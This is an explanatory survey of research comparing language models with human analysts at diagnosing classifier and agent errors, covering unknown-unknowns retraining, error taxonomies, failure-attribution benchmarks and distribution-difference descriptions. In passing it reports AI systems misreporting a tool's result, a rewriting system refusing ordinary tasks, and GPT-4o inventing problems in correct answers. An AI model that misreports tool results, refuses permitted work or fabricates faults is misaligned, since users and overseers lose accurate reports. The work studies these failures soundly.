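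The first version of the study, which covered only BERT, had a similar problem. Lippmann and colleagues reported average reductions of 19.54% for GPT-3.5 and 16.80% for people. The six BERT rows do average 19.5% for GPT-3.5, but 18.5% for people.

Even the equal-weight averages depend heavily on which configurations are included. The crowdworkers did better in five of the 12, and the gap ranged from 45 percentage points in their favour to 26 in the model's. Leaving out only the first row, the crowdworkers' biggest success, lowers their average from 21.7% to 18.6%. Leaving out QNLI puts them ahead, by 31.2% to 25.8%. The researchers give one count per configuration and don't measure how much it would vary if they repeated the retraining, so an average difference of less than two points can't establish which analyst is better.

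The evidence is stronger that the model was more consistent than the crowdworkers. GPT-3.5's examples reduced the number of unknown unknowns in all 12 configurations, and did better than relabelling in every one. The crowdworkers' examples did better than relabelling in nine of the 12, and made one classifier worse. Relabelling reduced the number of unknown unknowns by only 8% on average.

### Better on paraphrases, worse on questions

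Averages for each dataset show a much larger difference between tasks than between the two kinds of analyst overall:

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 27.7% | 43.7% |
| IMDB | 23.8% | 18.7% |
| QNLI | 18.8% | 2.6% |

Lippmann and colleagues explain this by familiarity. People judge in everyday life whether two sentences mean the same or whether a review is favourable, but they rarely have to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The researchers reviewed the QNLI responses and found that several participants hadn't fully understood the task. Because these participants had answered in good faith, the filters for careless work didn't remove their responses.

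The explanation fits MRPC and QNLI but not IMDB, where the task is just as familiar and GPT-3.5 did better in three of four configurations. The human lead on MRPC also comes largely from one result, the drop from 952 errors to 418. With Llama, the two kinds of examples left 149 and 144 errors under one attack and 164 and 140 under the other. These differences are small, and each retraining used only 73 new examples, so a few lucky ones could have changed the results a lot.

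The failure on QNLI may have little to do with explaining mistakes. Whoever wrote a new example also had to supply its label, and someone who misunderstands the task will get some labels wrong. Wrong labels can damage a classifier even if the hypothesis behind the example was good. The automatic filters checked the responses' length and resemblance to reference texts, so they would not catch wrong labels. Having a second person check the labels would have shown how much of the failure came from wrong ones.

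### What the work cost

The human study cost $1,072, at $12 an hour, and the GPT-3.5 work cost $46. The model also answered almost immediately, while Lippmann and colleagues had to design surveys and wait for people to complete them.

The price difference is real, but the $1,072 for crowdworkers paid for very quick work. The three datasets needed 2,668 new examples and as many hypotheses, which makes 5,336 pieces of writing if one set served both classifiers and both attacks. At $12 an hour, that pays for at most 89 hours, or about one minute per piece, and less if the researchers collected separate sets. The experts who traced failures in multi-agent systems needed about 27 minutes per failure.

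A company that employs an engineer to do error analysis would therefore pay far more than 20 cents per hypothesis, and would presumably expect better hypotheses. Lippmann and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes applications such as suicide prevention and criminal sentencing, perhaps by having them add their insight to examples that a model produces in bulk.

### Less confident, but still wrong

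An unknown unknown can disappear because the classifier stops making the mistake or because it makes the same mistake with less confidence. For example, a wrong label stops counting as an unknown unknown if its confidence falls from 0.66 to 0.64.

The attack statistics in the study's appendix suggest that much of the improvement was of the second kind. Across the 12 configurations, an average of 74.7% of attacks succeeded against the original classifiers. After retraining, the rate was about the same, at 72.9% with GPT-3.5's examples and 74.2% with the crowdworkers'.

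In some cases the two measures moved in opposite directions. For BERT on film reviews, GPT-3.5's examples reduced unknown unknowns by 34% but raised the success rate of TextFooler attacks from 88.5% to 93.2%. The crowdworkers' examples reduced unknown unknowns by only 19% but lowered the success rate to 63.9%. GPT-3.5's examples gave better protection against DeepWordBug, lowering its success rate from 59.4% to 50.6%, while the crowdworkers' examples raised it to 79.7%.

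Lippmann and colleagues report that the retrained classifiers were less confident in their mistakes across the whole range. They describe this as better calibration, meaning that the confidence scores match the true rate of correct answers more closely. This is useful when a system passes its uncertain cases to a person, because the person then sees more of the wrong labels.

It is weaker evidence that anyone had correctly explained the mistakes. If a hypothesis identifies why synonyms confuse a classifier, and the new examples correct that weakness, attacks with synonyms should succeed less often. (The attack programs start again on each retrained classifier and may find other words to exploit, so the rate need not fall by as much as the original weakness shrinks.)

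### Did the hypotheses make the difference?

In the 2025 abstract, Lippmann and colleagues conclude that language models achieve "human-like generalization and generation performance", where generation means writing the examples. The retraining results support rough equality between the two complete procedures, but they can't show equality in generalisation because the study never measures it separately.

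Neither the first nor the later version reports ratings of the hypotheses. The closest equivalent in the first version is an automatic filter that compared each hypothesis with a set written by the researchers and discarded any that differed too much. Such a filter may remove unusual insights as well as nonsense.

There was also no condition in which new examples were written without a hypothesis. This is a serious gap, because the instructions for writing an example included the original and altered texts as well as the hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis was useless, GPT-3.5 could have written something similar to those texts. The relabelling condition doesn't fill the gap, because it lacks both hypotheses and newly written texts, and either difference could explain why it did worse.

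Other work suggests that newly written texts can help by themselves. *LLM2LLM* (2024) has a teacher model write new training examples based on the ones a smaller student model gets wrong, without first describing what the mistakes have in common. With a Llama 2 7B student and little initial data, this sometimes improved accuracy at least as much as having people annotate more real examples. The teacher made logical errors in some examples, so the researchers let it build only on the original data to keep those errors from spreading. The setting is different, but the result makes it quite plausible that GPT-3.5's examples would have helped without any hypotheses. Tests of DISCERN, a system that describes the errors of text classifiers, include the missing condition without descriptions.

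Lippmann and colleagues could also have swapped the hypotheses between the crowdworkers and GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 wrote better examples from the crowdworkers' hypotheses than from its own, that would be evidence that people explained the mistakes better. If crowdworkers did poorly with both sets of hypotheses, their weakness would be in writing or labelling the examples. Without the swap, readers can't distinguish between these possibilities.

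### How fair was the comparison?

The crowdworkers had a clearer explanation of the task than GPT-3.5 did. Each participant saw two fully worked examples, while GPT-3.5 saw none. Lippmann and colleagues left them out because examples in the prompt led the model to write very similar texts, and they wanted the variety that comes naturally from a group of people. The instructions for people also explained that double brackets marked the altered words, which the model's prompt doesn't mention. The worked examples may have narrowed the crowdworkers' ideas, though, since one was about a synonym and the other about misspellings.

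The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The researchers filtered out inattentive and repetitive responses but did not try to select good analysts. The results therefore concern crowdworkers who had little time and only a short introduction to the task. A developer who knows the classifier and its training data could do much better, though even specialists can disagree about what a category of errors means.

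Some of the crowdworkers may have used a language model to do the task. In the first version, Lippmann and colleagues mention that responses from a small minority resembled ChatGPT's responses to the same task. They couldn't prove where these responses came from, but they cite other research that found crowdworkers were increasingly using language models. To the extent that this happened, the study compared a language model with itself, which would make the crowdworkers and the model look more alike than they are.

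### New failures, or the same ones again?

Extrapolation is the harder and potentially more valuable task, because it could reveal a weakness before anyone runs into it. The study can't show how well people or GPT-3.5 did it, because each training set contained equal numbers of examples from abstraction and extrapolation, and the researchers measured only their combined effect. In their slides for ORIGen, they list finding the best split between the two as a next step.

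The few published examples are not encouraging, because each extrapolation is a new instance of a pattern that the analyst already knew. In one, a crowdworker's abstraction says that the mistake may come from replacing words with synonyms, such as "bad" with "wicked", and the extrapolation suggests that someone replaced "bad" with "evil". The study's main illustration similarly moves from a classifier that is sensitive to "dejected" in place of "sad" to one that is sensitive to "despairing".

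In another case, GPT-3.5's extrapolation did introduce a different idea. Its abstraction was about replacing "appalling" with "horrifying", and its extrapolation was that the word "hypocrite" may have caused the error, because readers might disagree about whether the person in the review was one. This is a guess about one word, and a developer would need to collect other reviews that contain "hypocrite" to find out whether the classifier misclassifies them.

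The instructions may partly explain this. To prevent wild guesses, Lippmann and colleagues told both groups to stay with the same topic and look for another feature of the text that might be responsible. Proposals that stay close to a known failure are more likely to be right but less likely to uncover something new.

*HiBug2* (2025), a tool for finding slices on which image models fail, treats these as two separate methods. The first takes a known slice and replaces one of its tags with the most similar tag of the same kind. If a model fails on white dogs on grass, for example, the tool might suggest cream-coloured dogs on grass. The second gives a GPT model the list of possible tags and general instructions, such as to look for images that blur the boundary between similar categories, but no information about the image model's actual errors.

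A comparison of this kind would have helped to evaluate GPT-3.5's extrapolations. Without being given any mistakes, a language model can list things that usually confuse classifiers, such as sarcasm, negation and rare words, and the list would be right some of the time. To show that a model extrapolates from mistakes, researchers would have to find that it makes better predictions with them than without them.

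### Blind spots that the researchers planted

In an appendix, Lippmann and colleagues describe a check in which they knew the right answer because they had created the classifier's blind spot. They chose lists of positive and negative words and removed film reviews containing them from the training data, so the classifier was never trained on those words. They used an LSTM, an older type of neural network, because it starts without prior knowledge of language.

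The researchers wrote the hypotheses for this check themselves, describing exactly what they had removed. ChatGPT only turned each hypothesis into new sentences for film reviews. They then retrained the classifiers and attacked them with TextFooler:

| Reviews in the original training set | Number of reviews | Unknown unknowns before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,000 | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |
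| Random selection | 2,500 | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
| None with the chosen positive words | 2,439 | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
| None with the chosen negative words | 3,138 | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| None with a mixture of both | 2,438 | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |

The classifier trained on a random selection is the best comparison for the three with planted blind spots, because its training set is about as small as theirs. Its errors fell by 31%, while those of the other three fell by 74% to 81%. A correct description of what is missing from the training data therefore seems to help a lot, at least when the gap is this large and simple.

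But the first classifier had no planted blind spot, and its errors still fell by 55%. New examples can evidently remove many unknown unknowns even when the hypothesis doesn't describe a gap that anyone created. This effect could easily have produced the reductions of about 20% in the main experiment, so they don't show that the hypotheses from either people or GPT-3.5 identified the true causes. A condition with deliberately wrong hypotheses would have shown how much a correct one adds.

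The check also can't show whether the crowdworkers or GPT-3.5 are better at finding a blind spot, since the researchers already knew where it was. They could have measured generalisation directly by giving these classifiers' mistakes to the crowdworkers and to GPT-3.5, and counting how often each named the missing words.

### What newer models might change

The study used a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023, and later models are far more capable. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison with a newer model and a new group of people. The tie in the main results is therefore a poor guide to how current models would do. A stronger model would probably be better at catching references such as "John 15".

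In *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025), language models carry out the whole procedure. They sort a smaller model's mistakes into categories, propose one way of generating new training data for each category, and repeat the process. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the mix of errors changed from round to round, although some kinds persisted. Because people did none of the analysis, the results can't show whether they would have found better categories.

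*Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closer to testing explanation, although it concerns language models that generate text rather than classifiers. The researchers took four odd behaviours with known causes. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour to newer models without revealing the cause, asked for their five best hypotheses about it, and repeated this ten times per model.

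The right cause came up in all ten attempts with every model when the behaviour was misreporting a tool's result. Depending on the model, it came up in three to ten attempts for the switch from English to Russian, two to ten for a behaviour related to planning in poetry, and six to ten for one called answer thrashing.

Current models can thus often guess a cause that GPT-3.5, with its vague sentences about adjectives, wouldn't have come close to identifying. But a person had already noticed each behaviour and described it clearly, which is a large part of error analysis. An attempt could also count as a success even if four of its five hypotheses were wrong, so a developer would still have to test each one to find out which was right.

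## Agreement with error reports written by human analysts

Most studies that compare a language model's error report with a person's examine systems that generate text, such as translators and question-answering programs, rather than classifiers. Generated text gives an analyst more evidence about what went wrong. A wrong solution to a maths problem, for example, often contains the faulty step. For this reason, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, focused on tasks whose outputs contain something to interpret, which excludes many classification tasks.

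The evidence on reading failures and sorting them by type should still be relevant to classifiers, because the work is similar for any system. But a single failure is probably harder to diagnose when the only output is a label, so the success rates below are likely higher than they would be for classifiers.

### From single explanations to a list of failure types

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, built a tool that produces much the same thing as Ng's spreadsheet: a list of failure types with a count for each. It starts from outputs that an automatic score has already marked as wrong, and has two stages:

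1. Explaining: for each failure, a language model gets the task, the correct answer, the system's answer and a note on how the scoring works. It describes the single most important problem in one or two sentences.
2. Grouping: the model goes through these explanations one at a time, with the list of types found so far. If an explanation fits an existing type, that type's count goes up by one. Otherwise the model writes a name and description for a new type, with a count of one.

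One of the test systems had to rewrite offensive sentences politely. Suppose the first explanation is that the system left an insult in. The list is empty, so this becomes the first type. The second explanation is that the system answered a Russian sentence in English, which becomes the second type. The third is another leftover insult, so the first type's count rises to two.

The procedure keeps each failure in its original type, even if a better type appears later. Ng's developer, by contrast, rechecks the earlier images after adding a column for Instagram filters.

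Chirkova and colleagues print GPT-4o's finished report on this system next to a human annotator's. The table pairs the types that look most alike:

| GPT-4o's type | Count | Annotator's type | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate toxicity mitigation | 12 | Sentence not detoxified | 7 |
| Language preservation failure | 6 | English instead of Russian | 6 |
| Contextual meaning alteration | 5 | Changed meaning | 5 |
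| Extraneous commentary inclusion | 4 | Extra comment | 4 |
| Inconsistent task refusal | 2 | Refuses to answer | 6 |
| Tone modification through omission | 1 | Part of the sentence omitted | 3 |
| Non-toxicity commentary deviation | 1 | Reply instead of a rewrite | 2 |

A developer would learn roughly the same things from either list, although GPT-4o's names are harder to understand. The main difference is that GPT-4o's report makes refusals look rare, whereas the annotator found them almost as common as leftover insults.

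### How often GPT-4o and the annotator gave the same reason

The researchers wrote their own explanations for 297 failures from 12 datasets, which took one to six hours per task. They skipped failures that had more than one problem or that they lacked the expertise to judge, so this set is cleaner than the errors a developer usually faces. A second language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged whether the tool's explanation and the researchers' explanation described the same failure.

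GPT-4o's explanations matched the human analysts' reports in 66.3% of cases (197 of 297). Qwen-2.5-32B, which anyone can download, did about as well at 68.7%, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached only 30.7%.

GPT-4o's explanations matched a human annotator's in 66% of cases, but the rest were not necessarily wrong. When Chirkova and colleagues had a second person explain 100 of the failures, the two people's explanations matched in only 57% of cases. GPT-4o therefore agreed with an annotator about as often as another annotator did. The difference is too small to show that it did better, since a percentage based on 100 cases has a margin of error of about 10 points.

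The 57% also understates how much the annotators agreed. When a system reached its length limit and stopped mid-answer, one annotator wrote that the response was incomplete and the other that generation had stopped too early, and Claude counted this as a disagreement. On 50 pairs of explanations that a person had also compared, Claude and other strong models agreed with the person 85% to 90% of the time, so Claude's verdicts include some mistakes.

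Agreement varied a lot between tasks. It was 94.1% for semantic parsing, where the task was to turn pizza orders into a structured format, and only 19.0% for questions about lifestyle topics. A wrong topping is easier to spot than the many possible faults in a long answer about recipe software. The lifestyle figure is based on only 21 failures, and GPT-4o agreed with the human analysts on four of them.

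Chirkova and colleagues read the mismatches and found three recurring faults, one of which was that some explanations were illogical. In one task, an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. The system wrote a name in English when the reference was in Russian, so the two didn't match. GPT-4o's explanation attributed the error to extra information about Instagram's own account, but extra text can't stop an answer from containing the right name. Deleting the extra text and scoring the answer again would have exposed this mistake.

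Other explanations were too simple. In one case, a biomedical question was ambiguous, and the system's answer and the reference answer each fit a reasonable reading of it. GPT-4o wrote that the system's answer lacked the exact term "Leishmania species". That is true, but it only restates why the answer failed the automatic check, and a developer might try to fix a system whose answer was already reasonable. This is like explaining a classifier's error by saying that it chose "negative" instead of "positive".

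The third group consisted of valid explanations that differed from the annotator's. For one lifestyle question, the annotator's explanation was that the system had reached its length limit, while GPT-4o's was that the answer gave an incomplete overview. Both are correct, but a developer can learn which setting to change only from the annotator's.

In preliminary tests, language models also reported nonexistent problems in correct answers. When the researchers asked for every problem in an answer, GPT-4o tended to list three regardless of how many there were. The tool therefore uses only outputs already marked as wrong and prompts for one problem in each.

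### Grouping the same failures differently

Two analysts can explain each failure in the same way and still sort the failures into different types. Chirkova and colleagues measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which looks at every pair of failures and asks whether both analysts put the two in the same group:

adjusted Rand index = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that both analysts put in the same group, E is the value of T expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs each analyst put in the same group. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than expected by chance.

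For example, suppose there are six failures, A to F, which form 15 pairs. A person sorts them into ABC and DEF, which puts six pairs together. A language model sorts them into ABCD and EF, which puts seven together. Four pairs are together in both: AB, AC, BC and EF. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the average of six and seven is 6.5.

adjusted Rand index = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

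Moving a single failure to the other group lowered the index from 1 to 0.32. The index also falls when one analyst only divides the same groups more finely. If the model had split the person's groups into AB, C, DE and F, the index would be 0.38, even though the model would not have grouped together any failures that the person had separated.

On the real failures, GPT-4o's groups scored 0.14 on average. This is low, but no conventional clustering algorithm scored above 0.05. To test grouping by itself, the researchers also made up lists of failure types and had GPT-4o reword each type many times. The one-at-a-time procedure scored 0.73 on these synthetic lists. Recognising different wordings of the same problem is much easier than deciding how to divide problems into kinds.

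The 0.14 also includes mistakes from the first stage, because GPT-4o was grouping its own explanations, but these can't account for all of it:

| Task | Failures | Explanations that matched | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza orders | 34 | 94% | 0.41 |
| School maths | 17 | 88% | 0.04 |
| Removing offensive language | 36 | 78% | 0.36 |
| Translation into Russian | 38 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Following instructions | 34 | 56% | 0.09 |
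| Lifestyle questions | 21 | 19% | 0.00 |

In school maths, GPT-4o and the annotator gave the same reason for 15 of 17 failures, but they sorted the failures into groups that had almost nothing in common. Even for pizza orders, GPT-4o merged two of the annotator's error types, wrong toppings and wrong variables, into one called "entity mislabeling", although a developer might need to fix each type differently.

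Chirkova and colleagues conclude that the tool's reports resemble human ones, which is reasonable for the explanations but generous for the groups. However, only one person grouped each dataset, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed. The index for two people might also be well below 1, since people often draw the boundaries between failure types differently.

Giving GPT-4o all the explanations to group in one prompt worked just as well on the small real datasets, with an index of 0.15. But on synthetic lists, its score fell from 1 to 0.05 as the list grew from 100 explanations to 1,000.

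The researchers also used the reports to improve three simple systems, revising each twice. Accuracy on questions about dates rose from 4% to 62%. Most of the failures in the first report were correct answers marked wrong because the system had written the date after the letter of its choice. A person reading a few of the errors would probably have noticed this too, and the researchers did not compare their results with those of a developer working without the tool.

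### ErrorMap and its limited comparison with people

In its first stage, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' ErrorMap can use other models' correct answers to the same question, whereas CLEAR, an earlier tool, analyses one model's errors at a time. An analyst model uses these answers and the reference answer to list what a correct response requires. It then checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quotes the relevant passage, and gives the first major error a short label.

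In one example, a model had to find all positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2,001. Its working showed that 10, 10 and 1 fit and can appear in three orders, but its final answer gave only one of those orders. ErrorMap labeled the error "Incomplete solution set".

A language model proposes a list of categories from one batch of labels, then revises the list as it reads more batches. Later errors can therefore change earlier categories, which avoids the main weakness of the one-at-a-time procedure. The model then assigns every label to a category and can repeat the process within each category to find subtypes.

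ErrorAtlas has 17 main categories, which came from running ErrorMap on about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common is leaving out something the question required (15.6% of errors), ahead of misunderstanding the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%).

Most of the validation relied on another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91.1% of the diagnoses as correct explanations. When given an error's assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time, but guessing would give 50%, and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. Neither test shows that a person would have reached the same diagnosis.

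The most direct comparison with human analysts uses MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions whose creators had analysed GPT-4o's errors by hand. They attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to other causes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that ErrorMap produced a similar distribution. But the comparison can't show whether ErrorMap and the human analysts agreed on individual errors, because two analysts could each attribute 39 of the same 100 errors to reasoning without choosing any of the same ones.

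The researchers also reworded the instructions for diagnosing errors and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45 pairs, the labels expressed the same idea, with one containing the other. In another 30, they differed only in how specific they were, and in the remaining 25, they named different errors. A developer who ran ErrorMap twice with slightly different instructions might therefore get a different diagnosis for about one failure in four. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that some of these differences arose because one mistake can have several reasonable descriptions.

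The overall categories were more stable. A rerun with a larger sample and new wording reproduced 88% of them, and most of the differences were in rare categories. With a smaller model and half the original sample, the figure fell to 52%.

### When a program can guess the label without a diagnosis

A model can agree closely with reference labels without analyzing failures well, because the labels may be easy to guess. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested for this problem in benchmarks where the task is to identify which step or agent caused a failure. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method in Zhang and colleagues' study of this task identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

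Newer benchmarks avoid the cost of expert labels by planting errors. Who&When Pro, for example, adds an instruction at one step that leads the agent to make a mistake there, so the faulty step is known in advance. In one run, ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games, declares a book ready to put away before it has found one. An analyst would probably have to compare this step with an earlier one to recognise the mistake.

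Xu and Gao trained a simple program that scores each step using only the words in that step. It picked the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, picked it in 58.8% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 57.2%. An even simpler rule, choosing the last step with any written reasoning, was right in 310 of the 311 runs because planting the error had caused the agent's written reasoning to stop at that point.

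Language models can learn this shortcut. Small models that the researchers trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the faulty step. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which weren't trained on those labels, lost only 4 and 9 points. They evidently weren't relying on the shortcut, but they missed the faulty step in more than 40% of runs.

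A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A program that reads one step at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 82 correct out of 163, but the two succeeded on different failures:

| Kind of failure | One-step program | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |

The language model did much better on the natural failures, which are closer to what developers face, than on the planted ones. Part of the gap may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from a different kind of task.

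The scoring rule can also hide the difference between a model and a trivial strategy. In a third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to name every agent at fault in a conversation. Blaming all the agents scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counted as correct, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming all the agents scored 1.5%.

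Xu and Gao can't tell whether the one-step program detects traces left by planting the mistakes or mistakes that are obvious from the step alone. Either way, a study of error reports should include a simple baseline, because an analyst could have written "a synonym confused the classifier" for every TextFooler mistake in Lippmann and colleagues' experiment without reading the text.

### Comparisons with newer models

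In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people and two language models reviewed 127 answers that were marked wrong, given by models that read images and text. They judged whether each was a genuine error or the result of a bad question or reference answer. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the people on 88.2% of the answers and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.3%. This agreement is less impressive given that the people judged 107 of the 127 to be genuine errors, so always answering "genuine error" would also have scored 84.3%.

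*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a current model can match a human annotator. GPT-5.6-sol and two people marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in each of 42 agent runs. The model agreed with the people on 88.0% of these decisions, and the people agreed with each other on 86.8%. Most kinds of error are absent from most runs, so chance alone would produce about 75% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.54 between the model and the people and 0.47 between the two people. This suggests that the model agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

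Results are similar in some other fields. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), people labelled 200 data-analysis errors without seeing the labels from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and their labels matched Codex's 81.5% of the time (kappa 0.75). In *FormalRx* (2026), which concerns translating mathematics into a form computers can check, experts accepted 84.7% of a language model's judgements and agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. These experts saw the model's output, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

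*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that people agree with each other more than they do with language models on most kinds of translation error, and that the models have particular trouble with rare errors. Trouble with rare errors is a serious weakness for error analysis, because a developer usually knows about the common failures already.

In most of these studies, the model chose from a fixed list of errors. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) instead tests categories that a language model wrote. Four language models applied them to 117 agent runs that software engineers had labelled with 20 categories of their own. The two sets of labels agreed well (kappa 0.73) on the broad area of each failure, but a broad area such as "planning" may be too vague for a developer to know what to fix.

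Beesetty's study shows that the counts in such a report can depend heavily on the order in which categories are checked, even with a recent model. Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (kappa 0.93), but under its original instructions Claude also found evidence for more than one category in half of the failures. Often the tested model had both dropped a detail it had identified and made a late mistake that spoiled the remaining steps. The program assigned each failure to the first category that fitted. Reversing the order of those two categories changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models tested. Across all possible orders, the share of failures attributed to dropped details ranged from 26% to 76%.

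Claude also blamed models for mistakes in the questions. One problem says that each of Ibrahim's dogs has 13 puppies with spots, and asks what percentage of all the puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", which changes the answer from 89% to 11%, but the reference answer was still 89%. Claude reported that the model had dropped a detail in 27 of the 32 answers marked wrong on these translations, while the two groups of native speakers reported this in four and eight. One of the speakers noted, without being asked, that the model had counted no spotted puppies for Ibrahim because the question never mentioned their spots.

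## Recovering failure patterns that are already known

When a language model and a person explain a failure differently, comparing their explanations can't show which is right. A recovery test avoids this problem by using data with a failure pattern that researchers already know. They withhold the pattern from the language model, then check whether the model's description matches it.

### Proposing descriptions and then checking them

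In early work on this task, *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 describe how two groups of texts differ. The work was not specifically about errors, but the same method works for error analysis if one group contains the inputs that a classifier got wrong and the other contains those it got right.

Their system has two steps:

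1. Proposing: GPT-3 reads five texts from each group and completes a sentence about what distinguishes one group from the other. Repeating this with different texts produces 60 candidate descriptions.
2. Verifying: a second model, UnifiedQA, compares one text from each group and answers whether the description fits the first better than the second. The system does this for 400 random pairs and returns the five descriptions that best separate the groups.

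The verification step matters because each GPT-3 prompt contains only ten texts, and a description that fits those ten may not hold for the full groups.

The researchers tested the system on 54 datasets with two classes of text, which people had already described in words. For each dataset, they compared the system's five descriptions with the human ones and recorded the best match:

| Version | Same meaning | Close | Total |
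|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no verifying | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, with verifying | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, trained for the task, with verifying | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| Larger GPT-3, trained for the task, with verifying | 31 | 10 | 76% |

Verification alone raised the success rate from 7% to 31%. The scoring behind the 76% was somewhat generous, because the system had five tries and near misses such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports" counted as successes. Its top-ranked description had the same meaning as a human one for only 13 of the 54 datasets.

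But some of the human descriptions were inaccurate. One dataset was said to separate subjective sentences from objective ones, and several research groups had used it to test that distinction. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films. Zhong and colleagues reread the paper that introduced the dataset and found that its creators had indeed collected the sentences from those sources. The system's two descriptions were more accurate than the human descriptions, but they received the lowest rating because they didn't resemble them, and they account for two of the best version's six complete failures.

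The system also found a flaw that earlier researchers had documented. In MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the contradictions contain words such as "not" and "never" unusually often. Some classifiers therefore predict a contradiction whenever such a word appears. The system's description of the contradictions was "contains a negative statement".

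For a dataset of spam messages, the description was that spam contains more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues tested whether links affected the labels given by a classifier trained on the dataset, using ten of their own messages that contained links. The classifier labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after the researchers removed the links. The sample is small, but the result is counterfactual evidence for the description.

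They also compared the system with a person on ten clusters of similar Wikipedia sentences. One of the researchers read 20 sentences from each cluster and described what they had in common. Crowdworkers then used the descriptions to tell a sentence in the cluster from one outside it. They chose correctly 77% of the time with the researcher's descriptions and 80% with the system's. However, the same researcher had chosen the best of the system's five descriptions for each cluster, so the system's score depended partly on human judgment.

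### Finding a difference that the researchers created

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended this method by telling the language model what the user wants to know. They tested the new system, D5, on 300 problems with known answers, using texts written by language models.

In one kind of problem, most texts in group A are about sports and most in group B are about art. All the texts in group A are in English, and all those in group B are in French. If the user asks how the topics differ, "is sports-related" is the correct answer. "Is in English" is true of group A, but it counts as wrong because it doesn't answer the question.

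The table shows how often GPT-4's description was equivalent to the known answer, according to an LLM judge:

| Which description counted | Told the user's goal | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| The best one after verifying | 27% | 15% |
| One chosen at random, without verifying | 8% | 5% |

Most of GPT-4's initial guesses were wrong, and verifying them more than tripled its success rate. When GPT-4 was given the goal and its guesses were verified, it succeeded 27% of the time if the judge accepted only equivalent descriptions, and 53% if the judge also accepted similar ones. With newspaper articles instead of the artificial texts, the success rate was 55% when only equivalent descriptions counted.

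The figures for a model that is given the goal probably overstate how well it would do in error analysis, because a developer who already knows that the errors differ from the successes in topic has done part of the diagnosis. Without a goal, the test marks some true descriptions as wrong, so the 15% figure understates the model's performance.

Zhong and colleagues also used D5 on real errors. They trained two classifiers on different datasets, then compared the texts that only the first got right with those that only the second got right. According to D5, one group more often "has an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech". Crowdworkers confirmed the difference but put it at 8 percentage points, while D5's own verifying model had overestimated it at 24.

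D5 produced 3,296 descriptions across all its real-world problems. Having people check them was expensive, so the researchers selected 21 that seemed likely to pass, and 13 did. We can't infer from this what share of the other descriptions were true.

### Recovering school subjects from wrong answers

Stringham and colleagues applied the idea directly to errors. They studied question-answering models rather than classifiers, although the multiple-choice questions in one of the two datasets are close to classification.

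That dataset is MMLU, a large collection of exam questions labelled by subject. The researchers used its maths and health sections. The other is MathCAMPS, which contains 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with the skill it requires, such as solving linear equations in one variable. The researchers treated every label on which a model had an error ratio of 0.5 or more (at least one wrong answer in three) as a known failure pattern.

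They then tested four ways of producing descriptions, all of which used GPT-4o to write them:

- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the questions that the model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- D5 gives it questions that the model got wrong and questions that it got right, then checks each proposed difference against individual questions.
- IntegrAI turns questions into lists of numbers, looks for clusters with many errors, and has GPT-4o describe each cluster. It refines the description using counterexamples, which are questions that fit the description but lie outside the cluster.
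- Mapper graphs also start from clusters, and link those that overlap. The method merges linked clusters as long as this increases the error ratio multiplied by coverage. GPT-4o then describes the errors in the best merged clusters.

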